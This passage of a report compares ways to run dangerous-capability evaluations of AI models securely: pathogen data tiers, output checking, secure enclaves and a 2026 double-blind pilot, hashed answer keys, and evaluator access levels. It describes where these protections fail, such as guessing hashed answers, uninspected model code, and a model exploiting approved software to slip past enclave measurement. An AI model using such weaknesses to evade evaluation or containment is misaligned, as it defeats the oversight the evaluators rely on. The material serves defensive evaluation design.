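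Bloomfield and colleagues also raise a scientific objection to their own proposal. Their levels are based on the assumption that a model needs data from laboratory experiments to learn what makes a virus more transmissible or virulent. Some models already use genetic sequences alone to predict how well a virus will do. If future models can learn the dangerous patterns from sequences in the lower levels, strict controls at the top would not prevent it, and the levels would need revising.

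The supporters do not claim to have settled which data is dangerous. According to Newsmax, Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, a co-author, said that no expert-backed framework clearly identified the datasets that pose meaningful risks. She thinks legitimate researchers should have access to such data but nobody should be able to download it anonymously. Yassif also considers it an open question whether controls should cover only human pathogens or a broader range of biological data.

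NTI's framework for biological AI tools is a useful complement, because a misuser needs both a capable model and data to train it on. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) compares the two proposals and also calls them complementary. Neither has a track record that shows whether its controls would stop a determined attacker.

### How secure data centres check results

Medical researchers have more practical experience of releasing safe results from sensitive data. They use trusted research environments, which are secure computer systems where approved analysts run programs on private records without taking the records away. Bloomfield and colleagues mention OpenSAFELY in England, the SAIL Databank's British platform and an American collection of COVID-19 records. These systems follow the Five Safes, a scheme for assessing whether the people, project, data, setting and outputs are each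 safe.

An analyst who wants to know whether a drug increases the risk of a stroke, for example, first needs approval and signs an agreement that limits the use of the data. The analyst's program then runs on an isolated system that blocks incoming internet connections and controls which software anyone can install. The analyst receives only results that have passed a check. In some environments a person does the check, and some also keep a public log of every job that ran on real patient records.

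The checker's main concern is whether a result identifies someone. If a table shows that two people in a village have a rare disease, their neighbours may work out who they are. A common remedy is to hide any count below a fixed minimum or combine the group with a larger one. This kind of rule is easy to teach, and software can apply much of it.

Harmless results can combine into a harmful one. A table might show 50 patients with a disease in one town, and a later table that leaves out one street might show 49. Anyone who compares the two learns that one patient lives on that street. The checker therefore has to compare each table with earlier releases, just as the final reviewer in a sealed channel has to read the whole package.

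Bloomfield and colleagues suggest extending these checks to biological hazards. Checkers would block dangerous sequences, workable protocols and advice on improving a biological agent, and might release only statistics or summaries that nobody could act on. This would be much harder than checking whether a patient count in a table falls below the minimum, because only a specialist can judge whether a paragraph would get someone past a difficult laboratory step.

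The paper says that existing environments have worked at scale while keeping the data useful, although not for training large AI models. It gives no figures for the number of checkers or their error rate. These environments are therefore good evidence that researchers can work under such a system, but not that the system catches nearly every dangerous result.

The rules for trained models are stricter. A model may memorise parts of its training data, and no checker can find them by reading billions of weights. Bloomfield and colleagues would therefore forbid anyone to export the weights of a model trained on highly hazardous data. The same rule would suit an evaluation team that trains a model on dangerous biology.

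### What carries over to AI evaluation

The table compares the cases by what people tried to control and when.

| Case | What they controlled | Who decided | When | Whether it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird flu papers | Methods and data in two manuscripts | An advisory board, then the US government | After the experiments | No, the advice changed after about three months |
| US policy of 2026 | Federal money for dangerous experiments | Funding agencies, with advice from a federal body | Before the experiments | Too early to tell |
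| Toxic molecules | The list of new candidates | The researchers | Before publication | Only partly, because others could generate a similar list |
| Redesigned toxins | Sensitive data and software | Microsoft, *Science* and IBBIS | Before publication | Too early to tell |
| Pathogen data levels | New datasets | A proposed national board and local committees | Before data collection and release | Only a proposal |
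| Secure data centres | Results leaving the system | Output checkers | Before each release | In regular use, but with no error rate in the sources discussed here |

The case for early control applies strongly to AI evaluation. Deciding to remove a model's safeguards or train it in a hazardous subject is the equivalent of funding an experiment. Someone outside the team should approve that step, because a dangerous model could be stolen even if nobody publishes its answers. The approval could set out which subjects the team may test and what will happen to the weights afterwards.

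The rule about stopping work also applies here. A response may turn out far more dangerous than anyone expected when they approved the question. The operator cannot judge this, so the first expert who reads the page would be responsible for stopping work. That expert could halt the session and tell the outside approver within a day, before anyone types the next prompt. The team could then decide whether it has already learned enough.

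A release panel also needs deadlines for its decisions and for appeals. The US review body has 90 days for an ordinary case and 30 for an urgent one, which is too slow if a developer plans to release a model in three weeks. A panel could promise a score within a few days and take longer to review the full text.

Outside experts can check restricted results without making them public. SecureBio reviewed the unredacted chemical and biological section of a February 2026 risk report from Anthropic. SecureBio described the review as the first of its kind, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Ending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research*. Readers still have to trust SecureBio, but that is better than trusting only the company that made the model.

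The bird flu board's method is harder to apply to model responses. If all 18 voters attended both days in March 2012, they spent up to 36 person-days on two manuscripts, or 18 on each. At that rate, reviewing 500 model responses would take 9,000 person-days. A release panel needs simple rules for the easy pages, like those output checkers have for small numbers.

The greatest difference is that a paper or dataset is fixed, while a model can produce new hazardous text on demand. Bloomfield and colleagues favour controlling biological data partly because producing it takes money and expertise. Replacing a restricted dataset may take a laboratory and several years, but someone with an open-weight model may be able to replace a restricted response just by asking a similar question.

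The benefit of withholding a response therefore depends on who else can run the model. If the weights are secret and secure, the printed page may be the only copy of the answer, and locking it away removes the hazard almost completely. If anyone can download the model, locking the page away mainly denies others the benefit of work already done, such as finding a prompt that succeeds and having experts confirm the answer.

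A journal cannot ask a laboratory to repeat a dangerous experiment just to satisfy a referee, but an evaluation team can let a vetted referee watch the approved prompts run again, because the model can produce text on demand. The wording may change if the model's settings allow random variation, so the referee should compare scores over several runs instead of looking for identical text. This would let someone outside the team confirm the result without receiving a stored copy of the responses, as long as the team has kept the same model and a machine that can run it.

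## Electronic alternatives to paper

A sealed channel protects the test questions less well when the developer hosts the test. A secure enclave can keep each side's secrets from the other. Hashing protects only the correct answers, by letting people mark a test without a readable copy of them. Developers can also use their own systems to let evaluators question a model under supervision, which is the usual arrangement for closed models today.

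### How an enclave keeps two secrets

On an ordinary server, whoever runs the machine can read everything in its memory. An enclave encrypts its memory with a key that the chip creates at start-up and destroys when the enclave stops, so a cloud company that inspected the memory would find only scrambled data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains that software inside the enclave also encrypts anything it writes to disk.

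Evaluators also need to know which program will handle their questions. The enclave records the hash of each layer of software as it loads. The chip signs the list of hashes with a private key, which it derives from secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into it. This signed list is called an attestation. The evaluators compare it with the hashes of the software they agreed to, and send nothing if any differ. They also supply a random number for the chip to include, so nobody can pass off an old attestation as a new one.

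A matching hash is useful only if someone knows what the software does. Ideally the source code is public, and anyone who builds the program from it gets an identical file. A single honest person could then expose a substituted program by building the software from the public source and publishing the mismatch.

Suppose an evaluator has 200 secret questions and a developer has a secret model. One of them rents a machine with an enclave. The renter can switch the machine off but has no other special access. Both sides check the attestation. The developer can first upload a dummy model so that the evaluator can try out the marking code. Then the developer uploads the real weights and the code that runs them, and the evaluator uploads the questions and the marking code, using encrypted connections.

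PySyft, OpenMined's software for managing this exchange, runs nothing until each side has read and approved the other's code. The enclave then puts the questions to the model and sends the agreed results to one or both sides, as the parties have chosen. Shutting the enclave down destroys the memory key.

The code may contain trade secrets, so PySyft lets each side hide parts of it. A companion program checks that the hidden parts use only approved functions, such as adding two arrays of numbers, none of which can send data out. The evaluator can then be confident that the hidden code will not leak the questions, without learning how the model works.

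The agreed result could be a single score or the full text of every response. An enclave controls who receives the text but does not make it safer. A team using an enclave to receive 200 full answers about dangerous pathogens needs release screening just as much as a team that prints them. That team could agree to release only a summary, as EleutherAI did after the search of its training data.

An enclave also cannot replace an air gap. Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could help to test models with hacking skills, because a model that altered its test environment would change the hash and halt the machine. But the enclave measures software when it loads, so a model that exploited a fault in the approved software might leave those measurements unchanged. OpenAI's attacking agents found such faults in almost every service they could reach.

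### The August 2026 pilot

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first use of this method on a company's secret model. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a collaboration with OpenMined, Singapore's AI Safety Institute, the benchmark organisation MLCommons and the AI-auditing non-profit AVERI. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller and older models, and it ran on a single Nvidia H100 chip in Google's cloud.

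AVERI tested the model with prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, the benchmark has 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones in each language. The pilot used a reserve set that no model had processed. The subjects of these prompts included chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's institute ran a separate test with its own private prompts, meant to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

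OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that neither evaluator could see Gemini's weights and that the enclave hid the prompts and responses from Google DeepMind. To judge the responses to their own prompts, AVERI's staff still had to decrypt and read them.

The pilot went further than a 2024 trial in which Anthropic and the UK's AISI ran GPT-2, an old open model, on five entries from a public biology dataset. A leak in that trial would have harmed nobody. In 2026, a leak could have harmed either side, and both sides' security and legal staff had to be satisfied before the test could begin.

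Outsiders still cannot verify much of the result. Trask and colleagues give neither the model's scores nor the number of prompts, so their report is evidence that the method runs, but not evidence of how safe Gemini is. The published accounts also come from the organisations that took part.

The most important gap is that AVERI could not inspect all the code Google used to run the model. The plan was to use only functions from open-source libraries, but the engineers found this too difficult. The companion program therefore could not check all the code against the approved list either. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Code that runs a model has to handle the prompts in readable form, so AVERI's assurance that they stayed secret depended partly on trusting software it had not seen.

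The attestation had weaknesses too. Nobody outside Google can reproduce the exact operating system files, because building them requires private signing keys. Google's services also sign and verify the attestation. In theory, a cloud company could read an enclave's contents only by colluding with the chip's manufacturer. That is less reassuring here than it would be if the cloud company had no stake in the test, because Google also owned the model.

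None of this suggests that Google read the prompts. Even with these gaps, the arrangement protects prompts better than sending them to a company's online service, which receives them as plain text and can only promise not to keep them. Running a later test on another company's cloud would remove one of the conflicts of interest.

The enclave adds less than 5 per cent to the computing required. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review were the main bottleneck. These would take nearly as long for 50 questions as for 5,000, so an enclave makes most sense for a large test or one that the same partners will repeat.

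### Looking inside a model without taking it away

Responses alone may not reveal the knowledge a model contains, especially if it refuses to answer or withholds information. Evaluators can learn more from its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. But detailed access to activations could help someone reconstruct the model, so developers are reluctant to grant that access.

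Pour Demain, a policy think tank in Brussels, designed an enclave for this purpose. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, describe what an evaluator could do with it:

- record activations
- alter them and watch how the model's behaviour changes
- see which specialised parts of the model process a given text
- measure how strongly each part of a prompt affects the output

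Controls limit and monitor the data that leaves the enclave. The weights stay inside, and the evaluator can prove which tests ran.

Pour Demain tried the tools on GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights, using eight Nvidia H200 chips. The enclave added 33 to 38 per cent to the running time, compared with 5 to 7 per cent for ordinary use of a model. McCann-Sayles and Verma trace the difference to the link between the main processor and the graphics chips, which the enclave has to encrypt. Normally the software records a long series of instructions and replays it with one command for each token. The recording tool cannot work during a replay, so the processor has to send every instruction separately, and encryption slows each one.

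The percentages understate the total slowdown. In one set of timings, a task that took 0.445 seconds on an ordinary system took 1.567 seconds with the recording tool and 2.168 seconds with both the tool and the enclave. The complete arrangement therefore took almost five times as long as normal, mostly because of the tool. That delay seems acceptable for a few hundred questions. McCann-Sayles and Verma work for Tinfoil, which sells the enclave service that Pour Demain used, and their measurements concern only speed. The trial did not show whether the export controls would stop a determined evaluator from reconstructing part of the model.

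### Publishing hashes instead of answers

A hashmark is a test with public questions whose correct answers appear only as cryptographic hashes. Websites check passwords in a similar way, by storing a hash of each password and comparing it with the hash of what the user types.

For example, an expert might combine the harmless question "Which acid makes vinegar sour?" with its answer, "acetic acid", and calculate a hash, 7c41e9. (The hashes here are invented, and real ones are much longer.) The expert publishes the question and the hash. To test a model, someone combines the question with the model's answer and calculates a hash in the same way. If the model wrote "acetic acid", the result is 7c41e9 and the answer is correct. If it wrote "citric acid", the result might be 02bd5a, which shows only that the answer is wrong. There is no practical way to work backwards from 7c41e9 to the words.

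The method requires an exact match. "Ethanoic acid" is another name for acetic acid, but it would produce a different hash and count as wrong. Stray characters, such as the dollar signs that some models added to their answers in Reflection's tests, would have the same effect. Experts therefore have to ask questions with one unambiguous answer and specify how to write it, so they can't use hashmarks to grade a paragraph explaining why an experiment failed.

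The test's organiser does not need to know the answers either. Each expert submits questions with hashed answers, then answers the other experts' questions and hashes those answers too. The organiser keeps a question only if enough experts attempted it and their hashes match.

The main weakness is guessing. An attacker can calculate the hash of every plausible answer until one matches. Experts can make this expensive with a deliberately slow hash function. Suppose each guess takes one minute on one processor core:

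| Type of answer | Possible answers | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 2 minutes |
| A whole number of degrees from 0 to 100 | 101 | Under 2 hours |
| Any selection from ten statements | 1,024 | 17 hours |
| A name from a list of 10,000 chemicals | 10,000 | 7 days |
| A DNA sequence of 20 letters | 1.1 trillion | 2 million years |

With 1,000 rented cores, the attacker could search the whole list of chemicals in ten minutes. Including the question in each hash forces the attacker to repeat the search for every question, but that adds little protection when each search takes ten minutes. Only the DNA sequence is safe from this kind of search, and only if the attacker cannot narrow down the possibilities.

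A language model could narrow down the possible answers. If a model gives the right sequence once in 50 attempts, the attacker can hash all 50 answers and find the correct one within an hour. A public hashmark would also help beginners like those in the 2023 hackathon to tell a model's true answers from its false ones. These are serious drawbacks in laboratory biology, where the valuable detail is often a temperature or the name of a common chemical.

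The questions are also public, so they can draw attention to dangerous subjects. Because developers mark their own models, they can lie about the score. Hashmarks seem best suited to developers who want to check their models privately and have no reason to cheat.

### How much access evaluators get

In most outside evaluations of closed models, evaluators send prompts to a special version of the developer's service or visit its offices. The weights stay on the developer's servers, and neither enclaves nor hashes are used. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't say exactly what that means. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access, each including everything in the one before.

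| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Questioning the model, including versions without safety training, and reading its reasoning | Basic facts about training data, safeguards and internal tests | At least 20 working days |
| AL2 | Further training on the evaluator's data, and the probabilities of possible next tokens | Test methods and the settings used to run the model | At least 20 working days |
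| AL3 | Full access to activations and other internal values | Full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 working days |

Some evaluators have received less access than even AL1 provides. Charnock and colleagues mention that AISI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They think developers could already offer AL2 safely. When they wrote in January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried AL3 on a closed model. They based the levels on public information, so some private arrangements may go further. They also acknowledge that people could interpret the European code differently.

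A team that tests an open-weight model on its own isolated machine already has the model access described in AL3, though not the developer's private information. This access includes token probabilities, which give more precise results from fewer samples. For a multiple-choice question, the team could save paper by printing the probability of each option once instead of the answers from ten separate runs.

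Deeper access also creates more ways to harm the developer. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British defence and security institute RUSI, rates types of access against security risks as high, medium or low. A high rating means that an attack would be significantly harder without that type of access. The researchers consulted 39 experts, and Google supported the project.

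Permission to change a model's weights is the most dangerous type. It rates high for tampering with the model, bypassing its safeguards, using it to cause harm and keeping access after the test should have ended. Permission only to read the model's internals rates high for theft and accidental exposure. Permission to ask questions is among the least risky overall, but it still rates high for bypassing safeguards and medium for theft, because someone could train a copy on the model's responses.

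Evaluation data and results also rate low overall, except for accidental exposure, where they rate high. This fits the concern about stray pages and notebooks in a sealed channel. Hurel and colleagues recommend enclaves for access to weights, accounts that expire automatically and a deadline for evaluators to tell the developer about any dangerous ability they find.

The ratings are expert judgements about closed models, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. They mostly cover what an evaluator, or someone who steals an evaluator's password, could do to a developer. The matrix has no category for a developer learning the evaluator's questions, which was the main risk the August pilot tried to reduce. Someone who used only the matrix to choose a method could therefore overlook that risk.

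### Comparing the four methods

The table assumes that staff carry out each method properly. Its judgements combine evidence from the pilot with reasoning about the designs.

| | Sealed channel | Secure enclave | Hashed answers | Supervised access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy of weights | Strong | Strong | Not affected, because developers test their own models | Strong if evaluators can only ask questions |
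| Secrecy of questions | Strong on the evaluators' machine, weaker on the developer's | Strong if evaluators can check all the code | None, and guessable answers are exposed too | Weak, because the developer receives them |
| People exposed to hazardous text | Graders, reviewers and possibly those who handle the paper | Nobody if only scores leave, otherwise whoever reads the responses | Nobody if software does the marking | Evaluators and any staff who can read the logs |
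| Throughput | A few hundred short questions | Thousands of questions, after a long set-up | Thousands of questions with exact answers | Thousands of questions, within the time allowed |
| What people must trust | The staff and the locks | The chip makers, the cloud company and any code they cannot inspect | The experts' answers and the developer's honesty about the score | The developer |

A sealed channel is the easiest of these options to check. Someone with little technical training can look for a network cable, count the pages and watch the custodian lock the cabinet. Checking an enclave takes specialists, and even AVERI's specialists could not examine everything. But if the developer owns the machine, only an enclave can hide the questions from the developer.

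### Choosing a method

The choice should start with who holds the model's weights. If the evaluators can obtain them, as with an open-weight model, they should run the model on their own isolated machine. An enclave would add little, because the evaluators operate the machine themselves and don't need to hide the questions from its operator. They need to print full responses only when an expert has to judge the text.

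If only the developer holds the weights, the choice between supervised access and an enclave depends on whether the developer may see the questions. Supervised access is simpler and cheaper when the questions are public or the evaluators will use them only once. An enclave is worth the legal work and code review when the questions are secret and the evaluators want to reuse them on later models. The evaluators should ask for a cloud company that doesn't own the model, and decide beforehand how much uninspected code they will accept.

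Public hashmarks should include only questions whose answers are exact, obscure and long enough to be hard to guess. If a specialist could list the likely answers in an afternoon, the experts should keep the hashes private.

Some tests need both an enclave and a sealed channel. If a closed model will write long answers on a hazardous subject, an enclave can protect the weights and questions, but experts still need to screen the responses as they would in a sealed channel. The evaluators could create an encryption key on an offline computer in the controlled area and have the enclave encrypt the responses so that only this computer can decrypt them. Reviewers would then read the responses there, and no readable copy would reach an office laptop.

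An enclave behind an air gap would suit a developer's model that has had its safeguards removed and might also attack other computers. The evaluators would bring their encrypted questions to the developer's isolated machine on a new drive. The enclave would stop the developer from reading them, which would fix the main weakness of a sealed test on the developer's premises. This would be harder to set up than the August pilot, which relied on Google's online services to verify the attestation, because the evaluators would need a way to verify it offline.

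Hashes can also protect the marking guide inside a sealed channel. If the correct answers are exact names or sequences, the isolated machine can store them as hashes, mark the responses and print the total. Someone who stole the guide would then have to guess each answer. Graders of written explanations still need a readable guide, which belongs in the same locked cabinet as the responses.
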